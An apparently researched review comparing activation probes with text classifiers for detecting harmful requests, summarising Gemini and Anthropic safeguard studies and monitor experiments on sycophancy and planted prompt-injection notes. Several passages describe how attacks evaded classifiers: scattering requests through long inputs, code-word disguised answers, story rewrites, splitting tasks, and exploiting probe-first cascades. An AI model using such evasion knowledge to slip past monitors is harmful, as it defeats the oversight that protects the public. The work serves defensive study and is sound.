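- multi-turn hard negatives, which resemble those attacks but never become malicious;
- long prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, with or without a harmful request inserted;
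- narrative prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro has rewritten a short attack as part of a story.

The multi-turn attacks only partly test detection of context-dependent harm. They end up explicitly malicious, so a classifier that read only the last message might have caught many of them.

### Why a mean loses a short harmful passage

Most of the probes in the study are more complex than a single weighted sum. A small two-layer network first turns each token's activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Several "heads", usually ten, then score that vector, each with its own learned weights vₕ. The main difference between the probes is how they pool the scores of n tokens:

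- **Mean** (a plain linear probe): S = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.
- **Attention:** S = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)]. Each head takes a weighted average, and its learned vector qₕ determines which tokens get the most weight.
- **MultiMax:** S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ). Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token.
- **Max of rolling means:** v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t, vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ its attention weight. The result is S = maxₜ v̄ₜ, the highest average of any ten-token window.

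Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 6, and every other token scores −2. In a 200-token prompt, the mean score is (100 × 6 − 100 × 2)/200 = 2. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same passage, the mean is (600 − 1,799,800)/900,000, or about −2.0, which is almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful passage.

Attention only postpones the problem. In the table, an attention head gives each harmful token about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of an ordinary token. The last column shows a harmless 900,000-token prompt in which one token scores 7.

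| Pooling with one head | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 5.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Max of rolling means, equal weights | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.1 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean and attention rules miss the long attack, and the maximum raises a false alarm. Only the rolling mean classifies all three prompts correctly, and it would lose this advantage if the probe gave the stray token most of the attention within its window.

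The results on real long prompts follow the same pattern.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention-trained probe with MultiMax pooling | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% |
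| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Dilution also seemed to weaken the gradient detector on some attacks, but in this case a different pooling rule largely removed this effect. A probe with a ten-token window can still use context, because the activations of those tokens depend on the earlier text.

Flash Lite received every long prompt in full and still missed more than half of the attacks, so giving a text classifier the full context doesn't guarantee that it will find the harmful part. These prompts test whether a detector can find a harmful request among unrelated text, not whether it can recognise a request that is harmful only because of the text around it.

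### The selected probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-mean probe for closer comparison. Their main text classifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed detection prompt. None of the eight other prompts they tried reduced both kinds of error.

| Test | Selected probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
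| Narrative prompts missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |

On multi-turn conversations, the probe missed almost twice as many attacks as Flash but raised fewer false alarms. Both of the probe's error rates depend on its threshold, so these results don't show which detector is better.

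The researchers chose that threshold by minimising a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a hard negative. The data they used to set it contained no multi-turn conversations. When they reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, the same probe design flagged only 1.64% of the multi-turn hard negatives but missed 39.38% of the attacks. Flash's results stayed the same because it outputs only yes or no, not a score.

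| Detector and setting | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe, low weight on misses | 1.64% | 39.38% |
| Selected probe, main setting | 11.48% | 26.25% |
| Flash | 19.67% | 13.51% |

These three results could lie on one curve, with Flash at a more sensitive point. A direct test would be to lower the probe's threshold until it flagged 19.67% of the hard negatives, as Flash did, and then compare the misses. Kramár and colleagues do not report that comparison, but the results for some of their other detectors offer partial evidence. A 20-head probe with MultiMax pooling flagged 24.59% of the hard negatives and missed 15.44% of the attacks, so Flash beat it on both measures. The selected probe beat Flash Lite on both, since Flash Lite flagged 14.75% and missed 27.41%.

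The small number of hard negatives also limits the comparison. The rates are consistent with 7 false alarms for the probe and 12 for Flash among 61 hard negatives, a difference of five conversations that could be due to chance. For the attacks, they are consistent with 68 and 35 misses among 259, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

Changing the weights reverses the overall ranking of Flash and the selected probe. In the main results, Flash had a lower weighted error (2.04%) than the probe (2.64%). With the lower weight on missed attacks, the probe had a lower error (0.88%) than Flash (1.32%). Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results that probe's error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's.

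Much of the probe's 42.46% miss rate on narrative prompts probably comes from the pooling rule rather than from the story format making harm harder to detect in the activations. The same type of probe missed only 22.97% when the researchers replaced rolling means with MultiMax at test time. The two versions flagged the same share of multi-turn hard negatives, although the MultiMax version flagged almost twice as many short hard negatives. The activations therefore contained more evidence of harm than the selected probe used. Every narrative prompt in the test was an attack, so the results don't show how often either detector would flag a harmless story about hackers.

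The probe was trained for the task on labelled examples, very few of which were multi-turn attacks, while Flash had only its general training and a prompt. The probe might have done better with more multi-turn examples, and Flash with fine-tuning.

### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic's work on this problem began with a weakness in its earlier system, which used one text classifier for the user's input and another that read only the model's output. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers got past these classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking input, or by having the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the request.

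In the second kind of attack, the model's output is harmful only in the context of the earlier conversation. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless the reader knows that the user has assigned the names of flavourings to dangerous chemicals. The researchers therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. They used their existing input classifier for this, without special training.

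Paid participants tested both systems by looking for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The participants found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand).

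The direction of the change makes sense, but the evidence for its size is thin. If the old rate had still applied, 226,000 queries would have produced 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been about 21%. The two systems also differed in more than context. The old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and the systems protected different Claude models. The researchers consider the difference in protected models unimportant because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

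Reading both sides also required 50% more computation, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for a cheaper detector.

### Reusing the computations of the protected model

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much computation a detector could share with the model it protects. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons. The probes and text classifiers received the same prompts and learned from the same examples, so this comparison is fairer than the one with Flash.

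The researchers tested three kinds of probe. The first averaged the activations of all tokens. The second smoothed the token scores with a moving average, EMAₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5EMAₜ₋₁, and kept the highest value. The third appended a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information and read the activation at the end of that question. They also retrained the model's last layer as a classifier while leaving the rest unchanged.

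| Detector | Illustrative cost, as a share of the protected model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest text classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to the 25% text classifier |

The text classifiers in the last column were separate, smaller models, identified by their cost on the same scale. The costs are approximate because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

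The result for the added question suggests that prompting the monitored model with the classification task can improve a probe's performance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines why this works by varying the added text, to separate the effect of asking for any classification from the effect of naming the specific criterion. Its method adds the text to a copy of the model's stored computations and then discards the copy, so the model doesn't have to process the conversation again.

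An important limitation of the 2025 study is that its human-written attacks came from people who were trying to defeat other classifiers and didn't know about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model that the attacker is manipulating.

### A loss that leaves harmless openings alone

*Constitutional Classifiers++* trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe had to score an answer while the model was still writing it, even though each training label described a whole exchange. The researchers addressed this mismatch in two steps.

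First, they replaced each token's score with z̄ₜ, the average over that token and the 15 before it, so that one stray token could not cause an alarm. In use, the probe replaces this window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number. Second, they weighted the error at each position by how harmful the probe judged that position to be:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ).

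Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

For example, a harmful exchange might have three positions that score −4, −4 and 3, where the first two are a harmless opening. An ordinary average of the penalties is 2.70, almost all of it from the opening, so training on that average would push the probe to score harmless text as harmful. The weighted loss is only 0.06, because the third position has 99.8% of the weight.

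If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the ordinary average is 1.03 while the weighted loss is 3.04. Weighting lets the probe score the opening as harmless but increases the penalty for a confident false alarm. This suits a detector that can stop an answer at any token. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and they worked best together.

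This training method helps with the timing of a decision, but it does not guarantee that the probe uses the opening when classifying a harmful ending.

### Near parity with a text classifier

The researchers compared the probe with exchange classifiers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and from an internal model about a third of its size. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which avoids the unequal thresholds of the Gemini comparison. They tested each detector on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming.

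The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe that used every layer, and more often against probes that used fewer layers. The probe and the text classifiers had matched false positive rates on general conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, the area where false alarms are most likely.

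A probe that matches a much smaller text classifier may also still perform worse than the best possible one. The probe used activations from Sonnet 4, a more capable model than Haiku 4.5. In the 2025 study, a full-size model trained as a text classifier performed better than any probe.

The case for probes is much stronger on compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Probes need so little compute that a provider could run a separate one for each policy. *GateWatch* (2026) develops small probes for this purpose and includes a stress test with 1,000 of them running at once.

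### Why combining the two works better

Combining a probe with a text classifier can help more than their individual results suggest if the two make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights were already close to the best for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

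An average requires both detectors to process everything. A cascade gets much of the same benefit at a lower cost.

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The probe lets a prompt through if its score is at or below τ₁ and flags it if the score is at or above τ₂. Flash classifies the prompts in between. The invented figures below show how this can outperform either detector alone.

| Probe's score | Prompts | Probe correct | Flash correct |
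|---|---|---|---|
| Very low or very high | 80 | 79 | 76 |
| In between | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| All | 100 | 91 | 93 |

The cascade uses the probe for the first 80 prompts and Flash for the other 20, so it gets 79 + 17 = 96 right. Sending more prompts to Flash would lower its accuracy, because Flash makes more mistakes than the probe when the probe is confident.

Kramár and colleagues found that the best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either one alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because most of the combinations' confidence intervals overlap and they compared thresholds on the test data.

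Anthropic's cascade has one threshold. The exchange continues unless the probe's score exceeds that threshold, in which case a text classifier also examines the exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found that such a cascade could slightly outperform its stronger stage alone, even when the final decision ignored the probe's score. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors between the two stages.

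Suppose the text classifier alone would flag 1,000 of a million harmless conversations and 90 of 100 harmful ones. A probe in front of it passes on 10% of the harmless conversations and 99% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade flags about 100 harmless conversations and still catches about 89 harmful ones. The provider can then make the text classifier more sensitive and catch more attacks while keeping false alarms below the original 1,000. If the probe passed on all the harmless conversations that the text classifier would flag, the cascade would save computation but prevent no false alarms.

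Attackers can also exploit this arrangement, because an attack that reliably gets a low score from the probe never reaches the text classifier. A cascade that does well on a fixed test set could therefore do worse against people who adapt to it.

### The Claude system in production

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange, and a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 examines those that the probe flags. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

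The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The probe could flag exchanges liberally because most flags led only to a second check.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Production refusals |
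|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the system's computation to about an eighth of what the cascade of two text classifiers used. Newer models and more efficient software reduced it further. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

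The security gain is harder to judge because it rests on the discovery of a single vulnerability. If the vulnerability rate had remained at the exchange classifier's level, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. The more useful result is that people attacked the system directly for an estimated 1,736 hours and did not find a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. This partly addresses the worry from 2025 that probes had been tested only against attacks designed for other detectors.

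The size of the drop in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from its first published system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about 32% from the researchers' own version of separate input and output classifiers, which had a rate of 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Anthropic also says in its summary that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. The tests of the combined system don't establish this, because they didn't include attacks on the probe alone. The Gemini results are a reason for caution, because simply rewriting attacks as stories got 42% of them past the selected probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector.

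### Long agentic tasks in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic (2026) extended the same two-stage design to cyber misuse, according to its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. A probe screens all traffic, and a text classifier helps decide the suspicious cases. Anthropic gave long agentic tasks more weight in training because it expects them to enable the most widespread abuse.

On ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to build working attacks on browser software, Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. All these sessions involved offensive work, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. It also doesn't show whether detection depended on the earlier turns or only on one openly suspicious step.

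Other tests in the system card come closer to measuring detection across turns. An automated attacker could divide each task into smaller pieces and go back when the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. 10a Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 20 hours on a single type of task and found that the classifiers reacted both to alarming words and to the broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This suggests that the combined system uses context, but Anthropic does not report separate results for the probe and the text classifier.

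The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak that got past the safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

Activations and full transcripts also can't establish who is asking. Anthropic says that some security work, such as testing whether an intruder could enter a company's network, is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with whose permission. It chose to block such work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users, and set a wider safety margin that also blocks some harmless requests. It made a similar choice for biology, where it expected many false alarms at launch.

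On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. Each false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less, so the provider can tolerate more of them. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in September, keeps additional safeguards in both fields.

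## What activations add when the text classifier sees the same text

Even if a text classifier receives the same conversation, a probe might be more accurate, need fewer labelled examples or use less compute. The evidence is much stronger for some of these advantages than for others, and a lot of it comes from tasks other than detecting harmful requests.

### Original activations against a second reading

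Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors that used a model's activations from the original conversation with monitors that used the same model's activations as it reread an altered transcript.

Their main task concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. The model reads an online post whose author asks whether they behaved badly, and must answer yes or no. The user hints at which answer they favour. The researchers also ask the question without the hint, and they keep only the cases in which the model gave the favoured answer when it had the hint. The label is 1 if the model's answer was different without the hint and 0 if it was the same. The monitor receives only the version with the hint and has to predict whether the hint changed the answer.

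The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switch on after the conversation ends. The model then answers a question about whether its earlier answer would have changed without the hint, and the extra weights can use the model's stored computations from every layer. To check that such a monitor can detect something absent from the text, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, and the monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

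The researchers trained one monitor on the original conversations and separate ones on three altered versions:

- **reformatted:** the whole conversation, word for word, inside a single user message;
- **re-prompted:** the same conversation with a system prompt that describes it as a replay;
- **paraphrased:** the same post in another model's words.

All four monitors predicted the labels from the original conversations. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs. The last row uses only the gap between the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, without a trained monitor.

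| What the monitor reads | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Re-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations helped only a little. They beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014, and by about 0.004 on Gemma 4 12B, where the confidence interval included zero.

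The larger gap for paraphrases, 0.07 to 0.10, is easy to misread because paraphrasing changes both the text and the activations, while the label still refers to the original wording. In 13% to 17% of the test cases, the model's answer without the hint differed between the two wordings, so the label differed too. In those cases, a monitor given only the paraphrase lacks the words that decided the answer, while a text classifier given the original wording would have them.

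The original activations were also most useful on those same cases. Every monitor did worse on them, but the one with the original activations had the highest average AUROC on all four models, often by a wider margin than on the full test. The answer probabilities were much less reliable, with AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The model was probably close to answering either way on these questions, so that small details of the computation decided the answer.

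A second task tested prompt injection. An agent decides whether to accept a code change, and the tool result includes a planted note claiming that a human has already approved it. The monitor predicts whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. On Qwen3 14B, the original activations gave an AUROC of 0.94 and the best altered version 0.93. On Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.79, and the answer probabilities alone reached 0.82. The two larger models accepted or rejected nearly everything, which made them unusable for this task.

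Neither task involves deciding whether a user's request is harmful. Every altered version also still uses the model's own activations, so the experiment does not compare activations with an ordinary text classifier. The reformatted version comes closest, since it amounts to a text classifier as large as the assistant. Even the "original" activations came from replaying the exact recorded text, which worked almost as well as using the live conversation. A provider with the transcript and enough computing power could therefore recover nearly all of the performance. The experiment does not show how much worse a smaller guard model would perform.

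### Why a model's own behaviour is a favourable test

Any text classifier that understands the conversation well enough can tell whether a message asks for help with stalking someone, because the answer is the same whichever model receives the message. But whether Qwen follows a hint depends on Qwen. A separate classifier has to learn Qwen's behavior from examples, while Qwen's activations are part of the computation that produces its response.

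Even so, the advantage of a model's own activations can be small. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's activations, and others read those of a different model given the same question. Across the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, with results matching on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. Factual recall depends on what each model has memorised, whereas a hard calculation may be hard for all of them.

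Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a different method and found no advantage from activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter that model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters. Claude could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words, but none improved its predictions over the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the changed feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. Nobody trained the tools for this prediction, so a probe trained on the right labels might do better.

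Oldfield and colleagues' gain of 0.014 therefore comes from a kind of task that should favour activations. For harmful requests, the gain from original activations is likely to be smaller if the label describes the request, but could be larger if the label depends on what the model will do, such as whether it will comply.

### Gao's audit with a fixed false alarm budget

Gao compared activations with text classifiers that received the same history, on four tasks:

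- **High-stakes conversations:** whether a conversation in McKenzie and colleagues' dataset is high-stakes.
- **Refusal:** whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, predicted before it starts to reply.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B will carry out instructions planted in a tool result.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent that operates a website will fail its task.

For the first task, the text classifier used only word statistics. For the other tasks, it also used three forecasts from a prompted Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases to limit false alarms to 5% or 10%.

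| Task | Detector | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Text | 0.940 | 37.7% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Refusal | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Refusal | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% |
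| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |

Activations improved on text most clearly in detecting refusals. At the 5% limit, they caught 10.6 percentage points more refusals than text did (95% interval 7.5 to 13.9), with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% against 4.7% for text. At the 10% limit, the gain was 3.7 points. On the 762 test requests that did not appear in the training data, adding activations to text still caught 8.3 points more refusals than text alone at the 5% limit.

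Adding activations to text raised the share of high-stakes conversations caught by 26.5 points at the 5% false positive limit. This figure exaggerates the difference, because the thresholds were so strict that the text classifier's actual false positive rate was only 0.3%, against 0.7% for the combination. At the 10% limit, which gives a better comparison, the combination caught 74.2% of high-stakes conversations, against 66.6% for text, and flagged fewer low-stakes ones (2.3% against 5.0%). Activations alone were not clearly better than text at either limit.

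That result also provides little evidence about stronger text classifiers, since the comparison used only word statistics. Gao's rates fit the 604 medical transcripts in the dataset's test material, so the task probably concerned medical urgency more than misuse.

Activations showed no clear advantage on the two agent tasks, although both concern a model's own behaviour. On AgentDojo, the combination of text and activations made the same decisions on the harmful cases as text alone at the 10% limit, and caught one fewer at the 5% limit. On ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.871, but the confidence interval for the increase included zero. That task had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for Gao to set a threshold at either limit.

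### How a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can catch nothing

Gao also tested a version of the AgentDojo probe that averaged activations over the whole input. Its AUROC on individual attempts was 0.92, the highest for that task, but at the threshold for a 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions. At the 10% limit, it caught four.

For example, suppose that 92 of 100 harmless attempts score below every harmful one, and the other eight score above every harmful one. A harmful attempt then outscores a harmless one in 92% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful attempt also flags those eight harmless ones, so a threshold that flags at most five harmless attempts catches no harmful ones.

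Gao's way of counting made this worse. The AUROC compared individual attempts, but Gao counted false alarms per case, and each case covered up to ten attempts at the same task.

The main versions of both the probe and the text classifier also raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases. Their thresholds were meant to keep the rate at 10%, but the test cases differed from those Gao had used to set them. The test included 38 harmful cases, slightly fewer than Gao's planned minimum of 40.

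### Probes against language models on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues, who created the high-stakes dataset, compared probes with text classifiers much stronger than word statistics. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts to elicit harmful answers. The classifiers were prompted models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and models with up to 12 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the same synthetic data.

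The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The prompted 27- and 70-billion-parameter models did better. The comparison on Llama 3.3 70B is the most informative because the probe and the text monitor used the same model. At a 1% false positive rate, prompting the model caught 55% of high-stakes cases, while the probe caught 43%. So the model contained more usable evidence than the probe extracted.

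On a set of multilingual prompts written to elicit harmful answers, the probes beat every text monitor except the prompted 70B model. Both the probes and the prompted monitor relied on the 70B model, so its ability may explain their lead over smaller classifiers better than the use of activations does. On posts about mental health, the probes did worse than almost every text monitor, and the researchers do not know why.

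McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that harmless surrounding text could lower the probe's score. One prompt asks for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. In another, the word "jammer" got a high risk score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. This is a serious weakness in a detector that has to find one harmful request in a long conversation. But the researchers give no failure rate, and they tested only the probe on these prompts, so the examples do not show that text monitors would do better. The harassment request in the Barcelona prompt is also openly harmful without any context.

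In other comparisons, too, probes often beat simple text statistics, by margins that depend on the test. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the margin was at least 0.15 AUROC when harmless and harmful prompts contained the same alarming words, but as little as 0.03 on prompts from other sources. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word-frequency classifiers came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. An early paper, *Activation Monitoring*, found probes competitive with stronger text classifiers. These results don't establish that a probe classifies requests more accurately than a capable language model that reads the same text.

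### Do probes need less training data?

The best evidence that probes need less labelled data comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who trained detectors on different amounts of synthetic data. Probes learned more from small datasets than a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, and about as much as one with 1 billion. The larger classifier's results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers warn that better settings could change the ranking.

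Probes also adapted well to new kinds of conversation. In a summary of the same work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target datasets raised the probes' average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted 70B model. But they did not fine-tune the text classifiers on those examples. GPT-4o had labelled the data, so the probes may have improved partly by learning how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes", which the text classifiers could have learned too.

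Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) went further in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, training probes with only one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with balanced training sets. This approach would suit a provider with plenty of harmless traffic and few known attacks. However, the probes were trained to detect spam and dishonest answers. The study shows that probes can work with little data, but it doesn't show that they need less than text classifiers, because it did not include a text classifier trained on the same few examples.

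A prompted language model needs no labelled examples for training. In McKenzie and colleagues' main test, prompted Llama 3.3 70B beat probes trained on about 8,000 synthetic conversations. Probes can therefore save labelled data only when compared with fine-tuned classifiers. Prompting and probing can also work together. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a question about the task before reading the activations if the provider can spare the extra computation, because this makes better use of limited data.

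### Lower cost

Lower cost is the best-supported advantage. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs 2 × 8,192 operations per token, since each activation vector has 8,192 entries and the probe multiplies it by two learned vectors. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, that gives:

| Detector | Operations |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 16 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 trillion |
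| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 trillion |

The probe had similar accuracy to the 8-billion-parameter monitor but needs about a millionth of the computation. This estimate excludes the resources needed for the activations themselves. Gao found that saving activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight, though it took up to 41 megabytes of memory.

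A probe takes less computation than a separate text classifier, but it is not always faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the assistant, so it need not delay the first word of the reply. Probes have a clearer speed advantage when they check the reply itself, because a separate classifier can start on each new token only after the assistant has produced it.

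Only someone who runs the model and can read its activations can get these savings. A company that uses another firm's model through an online service usually can't train a probe on it. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors would also use more compute than a linear probe, because the model has to process an extra question with the added weights.

A probe is also trained on one model's activations, whereas a provider can keep the same text classifier when it replaces the assistant. Collecting labels and retraining the probe for every new version could offset some of the savings. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* suggests that this is not always necessary. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees when developers trained a base model into a chat or reasoning model. A probe trained on the base model still worked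 on its successors, and its AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test. Those tests used single prompts, so a provider would still need to check an old probe on full conversations.
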